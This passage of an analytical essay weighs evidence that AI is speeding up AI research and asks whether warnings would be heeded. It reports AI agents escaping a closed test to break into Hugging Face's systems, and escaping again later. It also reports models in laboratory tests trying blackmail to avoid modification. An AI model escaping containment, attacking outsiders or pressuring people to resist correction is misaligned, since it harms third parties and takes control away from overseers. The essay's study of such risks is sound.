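| Not easily | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| Easily | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The research output hardly changes. When code can't replace other work, researchers use the time they save on coding to do more of that work. When it can, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough to produce eight times the code.

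The argument fails if other work is a strict bottleneck, meaning that each project needs a fixed amount of both code and other work. Researchers who could produce code instantly would then spend all their time on the other half of the job, so they would finish twice as many projects and need only twice as much code. Kwa takes the eightfold increase as evidence against such a bottleneck. Someone who finds the bottleneck more plausible can instead conclude that most of the new code does little for research.

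Some evidence supports this second reading. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers who could use AI wrote an estimated 1.83 times as much code per task (range 1.2 to 2.6). If that still holds, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and research output rises by a factor of 2.1. If half of the remaining code is also barely useful, research output rises by a factor of about 1.5.

Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase, because output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level in two quarters when AI was already writing most of the code. He still expects that AI coding help has made researchers more than twice as productive. That seems a reasonable best guess, but the plausible range is too wide for code output to serve as a warning. It would help if Anthropic published how its researchers divide their time between coding and other work, because the three cases in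 the table imply very different splits.

Doubling researchers' productivity also wouldn't double the pace of AI progress, because researchers still need computers for experiments. Using one rough formula, Kwa estimates that they would have to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra instead starts from METR's estimate of the overall pace and infers what AI must be doing for researchers. She considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

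Progress comes from better software and more computing power. If each supplied half of the earlier pace and computing power keeps growing as before, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3, since part of the acceleration may not come from AI.

Software research in turn needs both labour and computers for experiments. If the two are equally important, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, which is 4 to 9. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so even a constant faster pace needs more and more help from AI. Cotra therefore puts the necessary speed-up today at about 10. She compares it to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. (Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would get in each other's way.)

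If the acceleration compounds, her naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In a simplified version, suppose the pace took a year to double and each further doubling requires the same amount of progress. The next doubling would take six months and the one after that three, so all the doublings after the first would take a year in total.

This goes well beyond what METR measured. Its main analysis found that progress was faster after October 2025, but not that it kept accelerating. Cotra's own point that ideas get harder to find suggests why the two might differ, since AI's help could grow quickly and still only keep progress at twice the old rate.

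The calculation is also sensitive to the initial estimate. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, the same reasoning requires software to improve 1.8 times as fast and labour to increase about threefold, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Cotra notes that her figure of 10 agrees surprisingly well with the staff polls, but this is weak support for her figure if people routinely overestimate their own speed-up.

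METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and agents have been much worse at designing research. Diminishing returns, scarce computing power, tasks that AI can't do and long training runs could each slow the process too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't examine the evidence most relevant to Cotra's forecast.

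A year therefore seems more like the fast end of the plausible range than a central forecast. Cotra herself calls the extrapolation naive. But forecasters have also recently underestimated progress. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### What companies could be required to report

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to government and to independent auditors. Some indicators, such as how a company divides its research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, would help to estimate whether an intelligence explosion is likely. Economists need this spending breakdown to estimate the returns to research effort, because they can't currently tell whether those returns are above or below the critical value.

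Other indicators would help detect an intelligence explosion that had begun. These include the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Companies would also report how they decide to use a new model internally, how they supervise it and what goes wrong.

If governments required only reports, companies would do the measuring themselves. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments could require outside evaluation before a company uses a new system internally, or place auditors inside some companies permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at nuclear power plants. The strictest rules would apply only to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research or above some level of ability.

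Publishing everything would give competitors the details that Anthropic wanted to protect. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, which could then publish industry totals. With so few leading companies, a total might still reveal a lot about each one. The researchers also think outsiders could begin with partly public information, such as estimates of headcount and of how companies use their computing power.

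Existing laws don't require most of this. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules, including those in California and New York, either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators to report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they largely decide what to measure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

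A company that doubled its pace of research without an accident would have nothing to report under those deadlines, because a speedup is not an incident. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. If AI were then progressing twice as fast as before, each audit would have to cover as much progress as used to take two years.

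## Whether a warning would be recognised and acted on

Better reporting would get evidence to governments sooner, but people sometimes do nothing about a danger they can all see. The best-known argument that this will happen with AI starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968.

Researchers asked students to fill in questionnaires in a small room. After a few minutes they let white smoke in through a vent in the wall and watched through a one-way mirror. The smoke eventually became thick enough to make people cough.

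| Who was in the room | How often somebody reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If each of three students had behaved like a student alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in 98% of groups.

The students who stayed said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" that would make them answer honestly. A common explanation is that people try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, so worried people in a group look calm to one another.

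### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, applied this result to AI. In outline, he argues:

1. People who see an ambiguous danger hold back mainly because they don't want to look foolish, although to them it feels like uncertainty about the danger.
2. A fire alarm gets them to leave by creating common knowledge that leaving is acceptable. Everyone knows it, and everyone knows that the others know it.
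3. No AI achievement short of AGI itself will do this, because people will be able to dispute what each one means.
4. Therefore people who wait for an unmistakable sign will wait until it is too late.

He supports the second premise by pointing out that most fire alarms are false, so smoke seeping under a door is a much better sign of a real fire. Yet people walk out when they hear an alarm and hesitate when they see smoke.

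Most of the essay defends the third premise. When a program does something that seemed to require intelligence, people can conclude either that AI has advanced or that the task was easier than they thought. Researchers learned mostly about chess from Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world champion. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was a sign of more general progress, but he admitted that anyone could argue otherwise.

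Experts also tend to judge how far off a technology is by how hard their work feels, and the work can feel just as hard two years before success as fifty years before. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939, Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he produced one in 1942.

At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two people answered hesitantly. One answer was that AI couldn't score 80% to 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding, where the best programs then scored 50% to 60%. A few months later, a program scored about 70%. He concluded that people who were confident about the next few decades had no model of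 progress that worked even for the next two years.

His prediction about disputes has held up well. He imagined that shortly before AGI, sceptics would point out that no AI writes computer science papers or holds a sensible conversation. AI now does both, and experts still disagree about how close AGI is. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives the example of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which could have served as an alarm if people had agreed beforehand on what it would mean. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, but people still did not agree on what it meant.

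The premise about embarrassment looks weaker. The heads of the leading AI companies now discuss the dangers in public, so a politician who does the same risks little ridicule. If embarrassment had been the main obstacle, stronger action should have followed. Competition between companies and between countries seems to matter more now.

### Grace's reply

Grace (2021) argues in *Beyond fire alarms* that fire alarms don't work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an alarm added, a participant surrounded by calm actors still stayed in the room. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left quickly when someone in a warden's vest told them to. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals despite the smoke and the alarm.

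She thinks alarms help in several smaller ways: they wake people who are asleep, give a cautious person an impersonal reason to act, and carry the authority of a school or fire brigade. None of these requires everyone to agree at a single moment.

Grace also doubts that embarrassment explains the original result. In an earlier experiment by Darley and Latané, people who heard someone apparently having a seizure were less likely to help if they believed others could hear it too, even though nobody could see what they did.

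She thinks concern about real dangers usually builds through conversation. For example, a small group of scientists began to worry about the ozone layer and investigated. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence of damage was strong, and several countries then banned some uses of the chemicals responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, also began with a few people. It led to the 1975 Asilomar conference on safety rules, although some scientists objected until the end.

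This is a good answer to the claim that people will stay paralysed until an alarm goes off, but the process can be slow. Chemists identified the threat to the ozone layer in 1974, and governments did not agree on a treaty until 1987. Grace writes in a footnote that she suspects coordinated action on AI will come too late. So she and Yudkowsky disagree less about the likely outcome than about whether people need an alarm before they act.

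Her most practical suggestion is to build an alarm by choosing a measurement in advance, getting a respected authority to endorse it, and agreeing on what everyone must do when it reaches a certain level. People can write such a rule years before an emergency without looking frightened, and those who later act on it can say they are only following the rule. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is roughly this kind of alarm, but few people would have reason to trust it fully, because the company itself decides whether the threshold has been reached and could lose money if it has.

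### What counts as a warning shot

A fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense would signal to people that AGI is near, whereas a warning shot would show them that AI is dangerous, whether or not AGI is near. One way to judge whether a harmful or alarming event reveals a larger danger is to ask whether the same cause would do more harm in a more capable system.

In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, partly because its software kept changing its classification of her. A more capable system would have recognised her, so the accident was a poor warning about superintelligence. An accident would be a better warning if a weak system caused it by pursuing its task beyond the limits people had set, because a stronger system with the same fault could do far more damage.

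An alarming test result can be a warning even when nobody is harmed. In laboratory scenarios, models have tried to blackmail people to avoid being modified, and that tendency would be more dangerous in a more capable model. But a sceptic can reply that the scenario was contrived or that the model was playing a role.

If a criminal used AI to write a destructive computer worm, that would be a warning about how people could misuse better AI, but it would be little evidence about whether AI might act against its developers' wishes. The public might not connect the worm with AI. The essay *AI fire alarm scenarios* gives a 10% chance that such worms would set off an alarm about AI, and a 60% chance that they would do major damage without setting one off.

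### Shocks and rules

*Will there be warning shots?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that warning shots are unlikely to help much. A superintelligence wouldn't make a clumsy first attempt that people could survive and learn from, so a survivable disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist made a biological weapon with AI's help, companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

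Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to warnings. Models' first escape attempts in tests were rare and happened in artificial settings, so few people worried. Slightly more serious attempts would then seem familiar. They add that developers usually respond to bad behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what caused it.

Their main precedent is COVID-19. They argue that even a small chance that the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, which experts still debate, should have been enough to end the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous, yet most of that research continued. But they acknowledge that by 2025 the US government was moving to stop funding it. The precedent may therefore show a slow response to an ambiguous event, which is less discouraging than no response.

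Other fields have responded better. A fire during a rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in January 1967. NASA's engineers found that damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line had probably started it, and that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made it worse. They redesigned the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions that attempted a Moon landing succeeded. Investigators also study plane crashes in great detail, which has helped keep fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours. Yudkowsky and Soares use both examples to argue that AI developers are not ready to learn from accidents, because they understand their systems much less well than spacecraft and aircraft engineers understand theirs.

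Drug regulation is a more encouraging precedent because accidents led to binding laws. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. Congress had been debating a stronger drug law since 1933 and passed one in 1938. In 1962 another reform was in trouble until news spread that thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States. The reform then passed, and it required companies to prove that new drugs worked.

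These laws count against what Yudkowsky calls the law of continued failure, that a system that fails badly and obviously won't suddenly become competent after the next shock. In both cases, though, legislators already had a bill when the shock came. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that shocks can help people who have prepared. They point out that some US officials had wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before the September 11 attacks and then used the attacks to justify doing so, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks.

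### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model that it hadn't released. The agents got out of a closed test onto the open internet, then targeted Hugging Face because it might have material they needed to complete the test.

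The Hugging Face incident was a warning shot, because the agents harmed an outsider in pursuit of a task, and more capable agents with the same tendency could do much more harm. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" to the world (Muncaster, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*, 2026). Other developers disclosed break-ins by their models around the same time, but ABC News notes that those models already had internet access.

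On 18 August, OpenAI paused some of its training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the break-in had surprised OpenAI's officials. In late September, the company announced another pause, this time in training its latest models.

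OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, defended the company in an MIT Technology Review interview summarised by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). He said the known escapes were accidents from May and June that involved the same few models and flawed testing procedures, which OpenAI had since dropped. The company now monitors all training runs and has moved 5% to 10% of its computing power away from training. However, it disclosed that agents had again reached the internet without permission after it took preventive measures.

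The incident met some of the four conditions for a warning better than others. It gave a clear signal that agents could escape from a test and attack outsiders, but the people who could act on that signal saw it late. In a related case, the Australian government said OpenAI took 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national health-care system.

People also interpreted the incident differently. Chen blamed testing procedures. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said it proved that safety would come from work "in the open, collaboratively, with broad access to AI for every defender". Delangue's company distributes open AI models, so his response fits Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that people will treat a shock as support for what they already wanted.

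OpenAI didn't fix its procedures in time to prevent another escape, but nobody can know yet whether there will be enough time to respond to a warning before superintelligence.

### What companies and governments did next

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, dated 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

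Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Axios's *AI leaders beg* reports that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a round of improvement takes six months, the wait would lengthen it by a third to a half. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain.

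Trump's position has shifted several times. On 14 September he dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. On 29 September he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, and on 4 October he announced an AI task force. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind "guardrails" if they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

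| Response | Evidence behind it | Who changed course | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | Its agents' break-ins and Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI | No; OpenAI decides when to resume |
| Employees' letter | Probably what they had seen at work, little of it public | Nobody directly | No |
| Amodei's call and plan | Apparently AI's growing role in AI research | Other company heads, in what they said | No; the plan would need new laws |
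| White House accord | Unclear, though it followed a summer of disclosed break-ins | The companies that signed, and to some extent the government | No, but it has deadlines |
| Trump's statements | Unclear | Trump, inconsistently | No |

State laws such as Illinois's requirement for annual audits are binding, but legislators drafted them before the summer's incidents became public. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action in response to the rogue agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026).

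### Working or being absorbed

These events could be read as a sign that the warnings are working. OpenAI paused some training within weeks of disclosing the break-in, whereas the ozone treaty took 13 years. The pause put the company at a disadvantage in the race, as did its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in alignment tests, which Reuters reported in September. The heads of competing companies publicly supported a slowdown, and a president who had called the danger a hoax signed an accord about it two weeks later. This looks a lot like the gradual build-up of concern that Grace describes, in which voluntary steps often come before rules.

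The other reading is that companies and governments are recognising the warnings but carrying on. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after the August pause, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting Altman raised the idea of a pause coordinated with rivals, but that agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI had also stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription because it was short of computing power, so slower training may have had commercial advantages too.

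The evidence on awareness fits the first reading better, but the evidence on control fits the second. OpenAI changed its procedures and slowed down somewhat, a stronger response than the "collective shrug" Yudkowsky and Soares described in 2025. But every company that slowed down can speed up again at will, and no government has used the incident to give itself the power to stop a training run.

The accord will soon provide a better test. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The companies may well meet both deadlines, since neither requires them to stop anything. It would be more informative to see how a company responded if an auditor found a serious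 problem in a model it was about to release and its competitors weren't delaying theirs.
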